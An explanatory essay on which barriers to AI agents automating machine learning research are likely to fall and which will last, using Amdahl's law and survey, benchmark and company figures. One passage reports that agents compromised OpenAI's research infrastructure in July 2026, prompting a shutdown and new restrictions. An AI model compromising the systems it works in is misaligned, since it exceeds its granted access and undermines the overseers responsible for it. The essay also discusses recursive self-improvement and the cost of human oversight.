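# Which barriers to AI assistance in machine learning research will fall, and which will last

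## Barriers to AI help in machine learning research: the basic ideas

Machine learning researchers look for better ways to build and train AI systems. They propose a change to a model's design, training data or training procedure, test it in experiments, and use it in the next large model if it helps. AI companies now give a growing part of this work to AI agents, which are models that write and run code, use other software, and work through many steps without a person directing each one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this delegation AI R&D automation. According to AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026, agents write code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI systems took over those decisions too, the outcome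 would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work.

AI speeds up some parts of machine learning research far more than others. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where a successful machine learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. But a training run that needs a week on a given set of chips still takes a week, however quickly someone wrote the code for it.

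Barriers to AI speedup can be grouped by what would remove them. A contingent barrier should shrink as models, training or tools improve. A durable barrier is one that better models alone would not remove, such as the time an experiment takes to run. Institutional barriers, such as access rights, security rules and required human review, come from organisations or laws. Much of the disagreement about the future of AI research is about which kind dominates. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to a high degree of automation and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. They also warned that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the camps start from different assumptions about how the research works.

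### One project, six phases

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks involved in AI research. Its six categories follow the research cycle: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The list is named after O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Economists use O\*NET to study automation, but its tasks for computer scientists are too broad for tracking AI research. Epoch AI's tasks are narrower. It split a task wherever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times.

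Suppose a small team at an AI company wants to know whether a language model learns mathematics better if the hardest problems come last in its training. (The project is made up.)

Somebody first has to decide that this question should get effort and chips before the others on the list. That takes meetings, reading and argument, nearly all of it human time, and doesn't yet use the machines that will train the model. A model can search the literature or suggest rival ideas, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote in the usage data behind OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

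The team then designs the experiment. It decides how large the test model should be, which ordering of problems to use as the comparison, and how many repeat runs are needed to tell a real effect from noise. An AI model can draft the plan and may spot a missing comparison. Toner and colleagues class this phase, along with forming hypotheses, as the work of research scientists, while research engineers do more of the work of running experiments and analysing results.

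Models spend most of their time building. An agent sorts the problems by difficulty, changes the training code and writes tests, and a person reads some of its output. At the workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than one person could have made.

Then the experiment runs, and the time it takes depends on machines rather than on people or models. Epoch AI divides this phase into monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service to users stable. People may only have to wait during a small test, but a large run needs monitoring. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring large training runs as relying on rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and they found little data on how well AI does it.

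Once an experiment finishes, AI can chart the results in minutes and look for patterns across runs. Working out what the results mean takes longer. Suppose the new ordering gains one point on a mathematics test. The gain might vanish in a model a hundred times larger, or the test might reward something other than mathematical ability. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) treats these as separate problems. Researchers can use a later run to check whether a small-scale gain carries over to a large model, so AI can learn to predict this. It is much harder to check whether the score tracks anything of real value, and ronbodkin expects AI to improve at this more slowly.

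Last, the team writes up the work, presents it, and asks for the change to be included in the next main training run. Models draft this material for people to read. Whoever allocates the chips then decides what comes next, and the cycle starts again.

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task while a person supervises and approves. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also acknowledges a deeper limitation, which is that the list describes how people do research now. AI systems that share results directly with one another might never need to write a memo, and they might make progress in ways that look nothing like current research.

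### Labour uplift is not the pace of AI progress

Labour uplift is how many times as much research work people get done with AI as without it. An uplift of 2 means a researcher does two months' work in one.

It is hard to measure how much AI helps with research, because people with faster tools take on different tasks. A researcher who would never have spent three days building an interactive dashboard will have an agent make one in ten minutes. This saves a lot of time on the dashboard but barely advances the research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Even the value estimates may be too high. In an experiment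 in early 2025, METR found that people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated labour uplift from code output instead of opinion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and AI helps with nothing else, then a standard economic model gives a labour uplift of the square root of eight, about 2.8. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree. The weak point is the assumption that a line of code has kept its value. If AI uses nearly twice as many lines for the same job, Kwa's estimate drops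 to around 2.

AI progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so none of these figures measures its speed. The best evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders largely have to take METR's word for how much AI contributed.

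Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the labour uplift needed to explain that doubling. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that the uplift now has to be about 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra's depends on very uncertain assumptions, and the staff's is a self-report of the kind METR has learned to distrust.

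Cotra pictures an uplift of 10 as a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is a larger gain than ten colleagues would provide, because they get in one another's way and do not produce ten times as much per hour as one person.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law explains much of how a tenfold gain in labour can turn into a twofold gain overall. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts left unchanged limit how much faster the whole can get. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If one part takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

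An illustrative project takes 100 hours: 50 of coding, 30 of waiting for experiments to finish, and 20 of research judgment (choosing problems, designing experiments and deciding what the results show).

| | Coding | Waiting | Judgment | Total | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 h (50%) | 30 h (30%) | 20 h (20%) | 100 h | 1x |
| Coding 10x faster | 5 h (9%) | 30 h (55%) | 20 h (36%) | 55 h | 1.82x |
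| Coding and judgment 10x faster | 5 h (14%) | 30 h (81%) | 2 h (5%) | 37 h | 2.70x |
| Coding and judgment take no time | 0 h | 30 h (100%) | 0 h | 30 h | 3.33x |

The waiting time is the same in every row, but its share of the total rises from 30% to 55% to 81%. Once coding is ten times faster, speeding it up further helps little. Doubling its speed again would save two and a half hours and raise the overall speedup only to 1.90x, whereas halving the waiting would raise it to 2.5x. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort, and says computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

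The example also shows that labour uplift can increase more than overall speed does. People put 70 hours into the original project. With faster coding, they put in 25 hours, an uplift of 2.8, and the project finishes 1.82 times as fast. With faster judgment as well, they put in 7 hours, an uplift of 10, and the project finishes 2.70 times as fast.

Real research differs from this simple picture, partly because automation creates tasks that were not on the original list. Chan and colleagues expect people to shift towards checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly, and ronbodkin's model of researchers' time has a separate entry for overseeing agents. Five hours of oversight would reduce the first gain from 1.82x to 1.67x.

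The other complication has the opposite effect. Amdahl's law assumes that the proportions of the work stay fixed, but researchers rearrange their work when one part becomes faster. Kwa's figures show this. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, but it could at most have doubled if coding began as half the job and every hour's worth of code still needed an hour of other work. Some of the code may be padding, but three quarters of it would have to be padding for the increase to fit that limit. People can also start a second project while the first one runs. The 30 hours of waiting then no longer hold the researcher up, though each project still takes as long from start to finish, and the extra projects need extra chips. "Waiting" therefore covers two limits, the time a single run takes and the computing power available for all runs.

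### Three tests for a barrier

A barrier that is large today may be gone in a year, and Amdahl's law doesn't predict whether it will be. Three questions help to identify which barriers will last.

- Does the barrier shrink when a new model arrives on the same hardware? If agents used to lose track of a large program and their successors do not, with the same chips underneath, the limit lay in the model.
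- Can researchers work around it? A team that cannot trust an agent with a week-long task can cut the task into day-long pieces. A barrier with a cheap workaround costs little even if it never goes away.
- Would it remain for a perfectly capable researcher? Imagine someone who knows every line of the company's code, never makes a slip, and guesses as well as the evidence permits. That person would need fewer experiments than anyone else, but would still have to wait for the ones that were necessary.

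The last question is the most useful for separating contingent barriers from durable ones, because it distinguishes the limits of the worker from the limits of the world. But answering it requires a thought experiment, while each new model provides new evidence on the first question.

Six barriers matter most. Context and memory concern how much text a model can take into account at once (its context window) and what it retains from earlier work. Task length is usually expressed as a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The lack of checkable rewards affects training. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt and training adjusts the model towards attempts that pass, but a lot of research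 has no such program. The other three barriers are judgment, computing power and waiting time, and access and review.

| Barrier | Shrinks with a new model on the same hardware? | Workaround? | Remains for a perfectly capable researcher? | Provisional class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and memory | Yes | Notes, search tools, good documentation | No | Contingent |
| Task length | Yes | Shorter tasks with checks between them | No | Contingent |
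| Lack of checkable rewards | Partly | Models as graders, stand-in measures | No, though slow feedback from the world does | Contingent, with doubts |
| Judgment | Disputed | People supply it, or more experiments replace good guesses | No, apart from the choice of goals | Contingent, perhaps slow to fall |
| Compute and latency | Only through better use of the chips | Smaller tests, parallel runs, more hardware | Yes | Durable |
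| Access and review | No, and it may grow | Other models or data, or a change of rule | Yes, while the rule stands | Institutional |

The middle rows are the least certain. Judgment counts as contingent almost by definition, because a perfectly capable researcher has perfect judgment. But we may not know how to train a model to have it, and a contingent barrier can still outlast several generations of models. Part of what people call judgment is also preference rather than skill. Whether a company should put its next thousand chips into mathematics or safety depends on what the company wants, and better predictions of experimental results would not settle that.

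The need for compute is also only partly a durable barrier. A stronger model may rewrite the training code so that a run finishes sooner on the same chips, or pick experiments well enough to need half as many. The part of the barrier that such savings would remove is contingent, and the durable part is the compute that a perfectly capable researcher would still need after making all of them.

### Why institutional barriers fit neither class

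At first, access and review look like lasting barriers. Even a fully capable researcher cannot use a cluster without permission. Better models can even make the barrier larger. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with significant new restrictions. In August, the company confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers found a partial workaround and moved much of the computing power to other models.

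But managers can lift such a rule in an afternoon, without a new model or new chips, and reimpose it the next day. AI also changes how hard the rule is to maintain. Chan and colleagues point out that automated tools could make oversight cheaper or more effective, while agents that produce more code and experiments per hour leave more to review. Whether oversight becomes easier or harder overall depends partly on the tools and partly on how much an organisation wants to understand before it goes ahead.

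A legislature could decide the last point for every company. Chan and colleagues list minimum levels of human involvement among the requirements that policymakers may have to consider. In the 100-hour project, adding ten hours of compulsory human review would lower the maximum speedup from 3.33x to 2.5x, no matter which model did the rest of the work.

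## The view that better models will remove almost every barrier

On the most optimistic view, almost every barrier comes from the limits of current models, and the next few generations will remove most of them. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, makes the fullest case for this view. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote it with Marina Favaro and also made the argument alone in a newsletter, so the two texts are closer to one opinion than two. OpenAI, which aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, publishes similar data but draws more cautious conclusions.

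### Incremental progress and fallen barriers

The case for this view begins with how AI systems have improved so far. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark describes a loop in which researchers scale up part of a working system, such as the data or the computing power, fix what breaks, and scale up again. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their network for any one piece of text), are rare in Clark's account. Most other research is engineering, or an old experiment with new settings. Clark and Anthropic both quote Thomas Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration.

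If that is right, AI can speed up the field just by being good at the loop, without inventing the next transformer. Clark accepts, though, that AI without original ideas would advance itself more slowly.

Clark then argues inductively, going through research skills one by one and finding that models first fail at each, then improve quickly, and in some cases score close to the test's maximum.

| Benchmark | Task | Early score | Later score |
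|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix real bugs in open-source software | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-bench | Compete offline in 75 machine learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |

Other skills were at an earlier stage. In PostTrainBench, agents give small language models extra training to raise their test scores. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions that AI companies' researchers had trained.

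Anthropic's agents have also worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Clark replies that all the benchmarks once looked like this, and that models then improved dramatically within a year at most.

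Research judgment is the hardest case for the argument from past progress. Anthropic admits that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and that current training methods may not be able to close the gap. But models also used to fail at explaining jokes and working out what another person believes, and Anthropic suggests that they may learn judgment too. As an early sign, it reports that in cases where a researcher had taken a detour, its best model's proposed next step beat the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November.

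### Data from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Benchmarks don't measure whether all this speeds up real research, so Anthropic also published internal data. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

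Anthropic's leaders have given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined similar earlier statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and advised against trusting such off-the-cuff remarks without more official support. That is a reason to prefer the lower figure, which came with a definition.

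The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which can't be exactly the same comparison because output was already rising in 2025. Output per engineer was flat until 2024. It rose once Claude could run code in addition to suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own.

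For session success, a Claude model judges each coding session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer looks like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reads these values off Anthropic's chart:

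| Type of task | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 80% | about 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | under 40% | over 80% |
| Open-ended | under 20% | 76% |

The gap between the easiest and the hardest work shrank from roughly 60 points to about 14. Harder tasks seem to follow the same curve as easier ones with a delay, as the optimistic view predicts. If they needed a different kind of ability, one might expect them to stay behind.

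Anthropic's last figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without AI. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff had estimated their gain at 50%.

By OpenAI's measure, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher by usage was spending more than $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges developers. Agents had also taken over the chore of helping colleagues fix their experiments. Several teams that held office hours for this saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

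Anthropic's ratio is higher, at six hours of agent work for every employee hour in August, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026). For the research organisation alone it was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of their report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The two companies' ratios are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's covers only the agents that employees run interactively. Neither ratio measures output, since an agent can work for an hour and produce nothing useful.

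High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. This fits the company's statement that people still set the priorities, but it is weak evidence for it, because a plan may take up a page and the code that carries it out thousands of lines. Even if agents chose every experiment in the company, planning would still be a small share of their output.

### How far the figures overstate the gain

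Anthropic concedes that eight times as many lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and Kwa converted the same figure into a labour uplift of only about 2.5. Bad code doesn't seem to be the main reason for the difference. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that the company deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than people's. It also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't, and found that adopters' output rose substantially afterwards. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, and those with a large coding project ahead had more reason to start.

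The bigger problem is the gap between speed and value in METR's survey of technical workers. To show how wide it can get, METR gives the example of somebody who spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and gets no help from AI with anything else. Without AI, that week's tasks would have taken 3.9 weeks, so this person can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast, even if the website hardly matters. Anthropic's staff reported almost exactly the same gain.

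Anthropic tried to avoid this by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless, but METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of their present tasks anyway. Those tasks have certainly changed. In the earlier staff survey, 27% of the work people did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but if no one would have spent four years on them, Anthropic did not gain four years of research.

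METR's figures for value also have problems. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and it had little means of checking respondents' estimates against what they achieved. It looked closely at seven people who had put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent estimated much smaller gains of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. These figures rise steadily, but far more slowly than the benchmark results. However, the survey closed in April 2026, and most respondents worked outside the leading AI companies.

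Even an accurate figure for each person would not show how much AI adds to overall progress. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic had published no breakdown separating AI's contribution from that of more computing power, more data and human research. It also reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called the publication a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself.

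METR's October assessment, which attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, partly fills that gap. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated R&D. So the acceleration seems real, though smaller than the headline numbers. Marcus's point still holds, because people were directing the work.

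### Whether the easiest barriers fell first

Every benchmark on Clark's list is scored automatically. A program can check whether a bug fix passes the project's tests or a replication matches the published results, so companies can train models on large numbers of similar tasks. Clark makes this caveat about kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on a chip, but it applies equally to the test in which Claude made a small training program run 52 times faster. METR warns more generally that benchmarks may cover only work that is easy to evaluate.

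This weakens the induction considerably, because one would expect the same run of successes on such tasks whether models were going to learn every research skill or only the skills that a program can score.

The session data are better evidence, since engineers brought real problems with no scoring program attached. But Anthropic's own example of an open-ended problem had a clear test of success. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible. It confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would have taken a person two or three days. Nobody knew in advance how to solve the problem, but any fix could be checked by seeing whether the jobs stopped crashing. A decision about whether a surprising result deserves a month of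 follow-up has no such test, and a model that judges the session afterwards may not be able to tell whether the decision was good.

Anthropic's comparison with jokes is a partial answer. Models learned to explain jokes even though no simple program can check whether an explanation is correct. But they had a great deal of human writing about jokes to learn from, and laboratories leave far fewer public records of why they dropped one experiment for another and how that turned out.

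Clark shares some of this doubt and gives a 60% chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, but only 30% for 2027, because Clark thinks research needs some creativity that AI had not yet clearly displayed. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, that would count against the view, because Clark thinks it would mean the present approach to AI probably has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to invent a way around.

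### If models never acquire good judgment

Anthropic argues that even if Claude never becomes good at judgment, each researcher can still steer far more work than before if setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest.

By Amdahl's law, if direction takes up 5% of people's working time and AI takes over all the rest, the labour uplift is 20-fold. At 9%, it is about 11-fold. The uplift therefore depends heavily on whether the share is that small. In the 100-hour project described earlier, judgment took 20 of the 70 human hours, so the uplift could not exceed 3.5-fold while people still supplied it.

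People also do more than set direction now. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the six months before its report needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of agents, and this "meta-work" has grown from 10% to 22%, according to the Korean summary. Better models should need less correction, which would remove some of this burden. But choosing among projects may get harder, because Anthropic's staff already come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

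Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI does most of the development work while people continue to set directions and judge results. It considers a stall unlikely, but accepts that scaling up training may not produce great research judgment, or that shortages of chips and electricity may hold progress back. Anthropic says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute. The company expects that even if AI took over the whole process, the pace would depend on how much compute is available and how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

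## The view that compute and experiment time will remain the limit

Anthropic expects compute to limit the speed of research once AI runs the whole research process. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect compute to become the limit much sooner, as they argued in early 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They then co-founded Mechanize, which works on automating ordinary jobs, and Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind.

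Erdil and Barnett were arguing against the idea of a software-only singularity, a feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips. In this loop, AI researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms again. Erdil and Barnett replied that the loop keeps going only if effort alone can produce the discoveries. If research also needs data from experiments, and effort is a poor substitute for data, the acceleration lasts until the experiments have used up the compute, and continuing it then requires more chips.

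The evidence they offered is weaker than their argument about how machine learning research works, and they called the quality of all three pieces low. First, among the software fields they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. That suggests compute matters, but two similar growth rates can't show how much. Second, they cited an estimate from American manufacturing, where labour replaces machinery rather poorly. Third, they noted that earlier automation, from software libraries to coding assistants, had sped up research only marginally. METR has since weakened this last point by attributing most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

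### Ideas need tests, and tests need chips

Researchers can rarely predict from theory which change to a model will help, so an untested idea is worth little. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which amounts to 900 times as much labour. The researchers guessed that AI would progress 2 to 20 times faster. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments already had to wait for compute.

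The sample was only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks, and they answered in March 2024, before agents did much research. But the gap between 900 and 20 is so large that it would remain even if the answers were off by a good deal. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute.

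The main reply comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they accept that a fixed amount of compute limits how many experiments can run at once, but answer that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs. Davidson develops the point in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), arguing that research needs compute only to run experiments. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The input that Erdil and Barnett hold fixed would then grow along with the labour.

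AI researchers could also waste fewer runs. Forethought's interviewees mentioned stopping failed experiments early, watching every run constantly, and removing subtle bugs. One counted a misguided question as a kind of bug and thought avoiding such mistakes would save a lot. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing well would matter a great deal. Less hopeful interviewees said that people already choose experiments well, that noisy results limit how well anybody could choose, and that big runs lose little time to bugs because teams find the bugs at small scale first.

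Even if AI cuts waste as much as optimists hope, the gain is limited. Suppose a laboratory learns nothing from 60 of its 100 experiments. A researcher who replaced all 60 with useful ones would get 2.5 times as many useful results from the same chips, but could not repeat the gain. Good ideas also get harder to find, so each new one takes more tests. Reducing the compute each experiment needs is the more important reply to this view, because algorithms can keep improving after the waste is gone.

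Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat it as an open question whether researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by designing and choosing them carefully. Erdil and Barnett's comparison with manufacturing suggests that they can't do this very well, but Davidson objects that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of trying an idea on a small model first.

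AI systems that do research also need compute to run. A post on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argued that the top laboratories are too short of compute to let these systems freely use billions of dollars' worth of it. A reply there called this "somewhat wild", since fast-moving AI researchers would save far more compute than they used. That is true if they are fast-moving, but whether they would be is disputed.

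### Why some tests may have to be large

Small experiments help only if their results hold for large models, and sometimes they don't. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Small experiments can also miss methods that help only large models. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2 at all, so a team that tested it only on the small models might have dropped it.

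Sceptics conclude from such cases that the experiments that count are those near the frontier, which use a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest training runs. Suppose a laboratory trusts only tests that use at least 1% of the compute of its biggest run, and has as much compute for testing as for that run. It can run at most 100 decisive tests. If the next big run is ten times larger, each decisive test needs ten times as much compute, so the laboratory needs ten times the testing compute to stay at 100. Without new hardware, neither the biggest run nor the testing compute can grow, so the limit stays at 100 however many AI researchers want to run tests and however efficient their algorithms become.

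This is the best answer to the claim that experiments need less and less compute. Greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more tests on models of a given size or ability, but if each test has to use a fixed share of the laboratory's compute, it can't run any more of them.

The first of Davidson's two replies is that researchers can extrapolate. They can test a method at several small sizes, fit a curve, and estimate how it would perform at a large one. How well this works depends on the method. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, with 10<sup>15</sup> calculations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more training. Anyone who ran both of these small tests would have seen the transformer's lead growing. Extrapolation works well in a case like this, but it can't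 predict the benefit of a method that helps only once the model reaches a certain size, because the smaller tests show no trend to extend.

The second reply is that the near-frontier argument doesn't fit past progress. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

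This is a good objection, but some of the recorded progress may itself depend on growing compute. Epoch AI reports that two changes account for most of the efficiency gain in Gundlach's study, which exceeds 20,000-fold at the largest scale. These were the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both improve efficiency more as training runs grow. Some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be old ideas producing larger gains at larger scale, and that source of progress would end if training runs stopped growing. The 20,000-fold figure is also extrapolated from small experiments across five orders of magnitude, and sceptics distrust that kind of extrapolation.

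Better data may explain more of the progress than either change. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), describes a study that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that data contributed more than design to progress in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The main improvements were better filtering and better synthetic data (text generated by models). If this is right, AI researchers might have plenty to improve without a larger training run, though they would still have to test each new dataset. Epoch AI notes that gains from data could depend on scale too.

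Eth and Davidson have since joined a larger group in writing a more cautious paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which calls the evidence on compute mixed. The paper says that low-compute experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, that extrapolation from very small scales already works in some cases, and that nobody yet has the data to settle the matter.

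### Four lessons a year

The other limit is serial time, which applies when one experiment has to finish before the next can begin. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, current frontier training runs can last three months or more. If each experiment requires a three-month run and depends on the result of the previous one, a laboratory can complete at most four a year.

Suppose a laboratory's training runs take three months each, and its researchers spend two weeks after each run studying the result and planning the next one. A full cycle then takes three and a half months, so they complete about 3.4 a year. An AI that did the two weeks' work instantly would raise this to four, a gain of 17%. With a hundred times as many chips, the laboratory could do a hundred runs in parallel and collect 400 results a year, but they would still come in four rounds, and no run could build on results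 from the same round. Using the extra chips on a single run would shorten it, but only up to a point, because each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

Research can also be limited by how well large teams divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* separates this ability from the raw inputs to research. Whichever is scarcer sets the limit. In the past, the inputs were usually scarcer. If automation multiplies them very quickly, the ability to use them together may become scarcer instead. Teams of AI agents are an early attempt to improve that ability.

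The limit of four lessons holds only if each run takes three months, and Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten the runs. If every lesson made the next run 20% shorter, seven runs would fit into the first year. If every lesson halved it, the runs would last 3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75, and any number of them would fit within six months. Both rates are invented, and no real laboratory could keep halving the time forever. But progress can accelerate even when researchers have to wait for experiments, provided the waits shrink fast enough.

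However, a company may prefer to use the same saving to train a more capable model, in which case training would still take three months and the company would still get four lessons a year. It can also avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, which Chan, Winter and colleagues list as a workaround. They say it is unclear how far this or shorter training can go.

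### Chips and electricity

If software can't overcome these limits, companies need more hardware, and factories and power stations take longer to build than software does. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI could speed up their construction too, but it would first have to spread through the whole semiconductor supply chain, and probably through the industries that supply it, which is a much bigger job than automating a few thousand researchers.

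Even so, the supply of compute may keep growing quickly for some years. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI judged that compute, hardware and energy could all keep growing on trend until 2030, but listed shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply if it outbids others, but only until there are few chips left to buy. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and his guest Dylan Patel argued that the two companies can pay more because they earn more from each chip.

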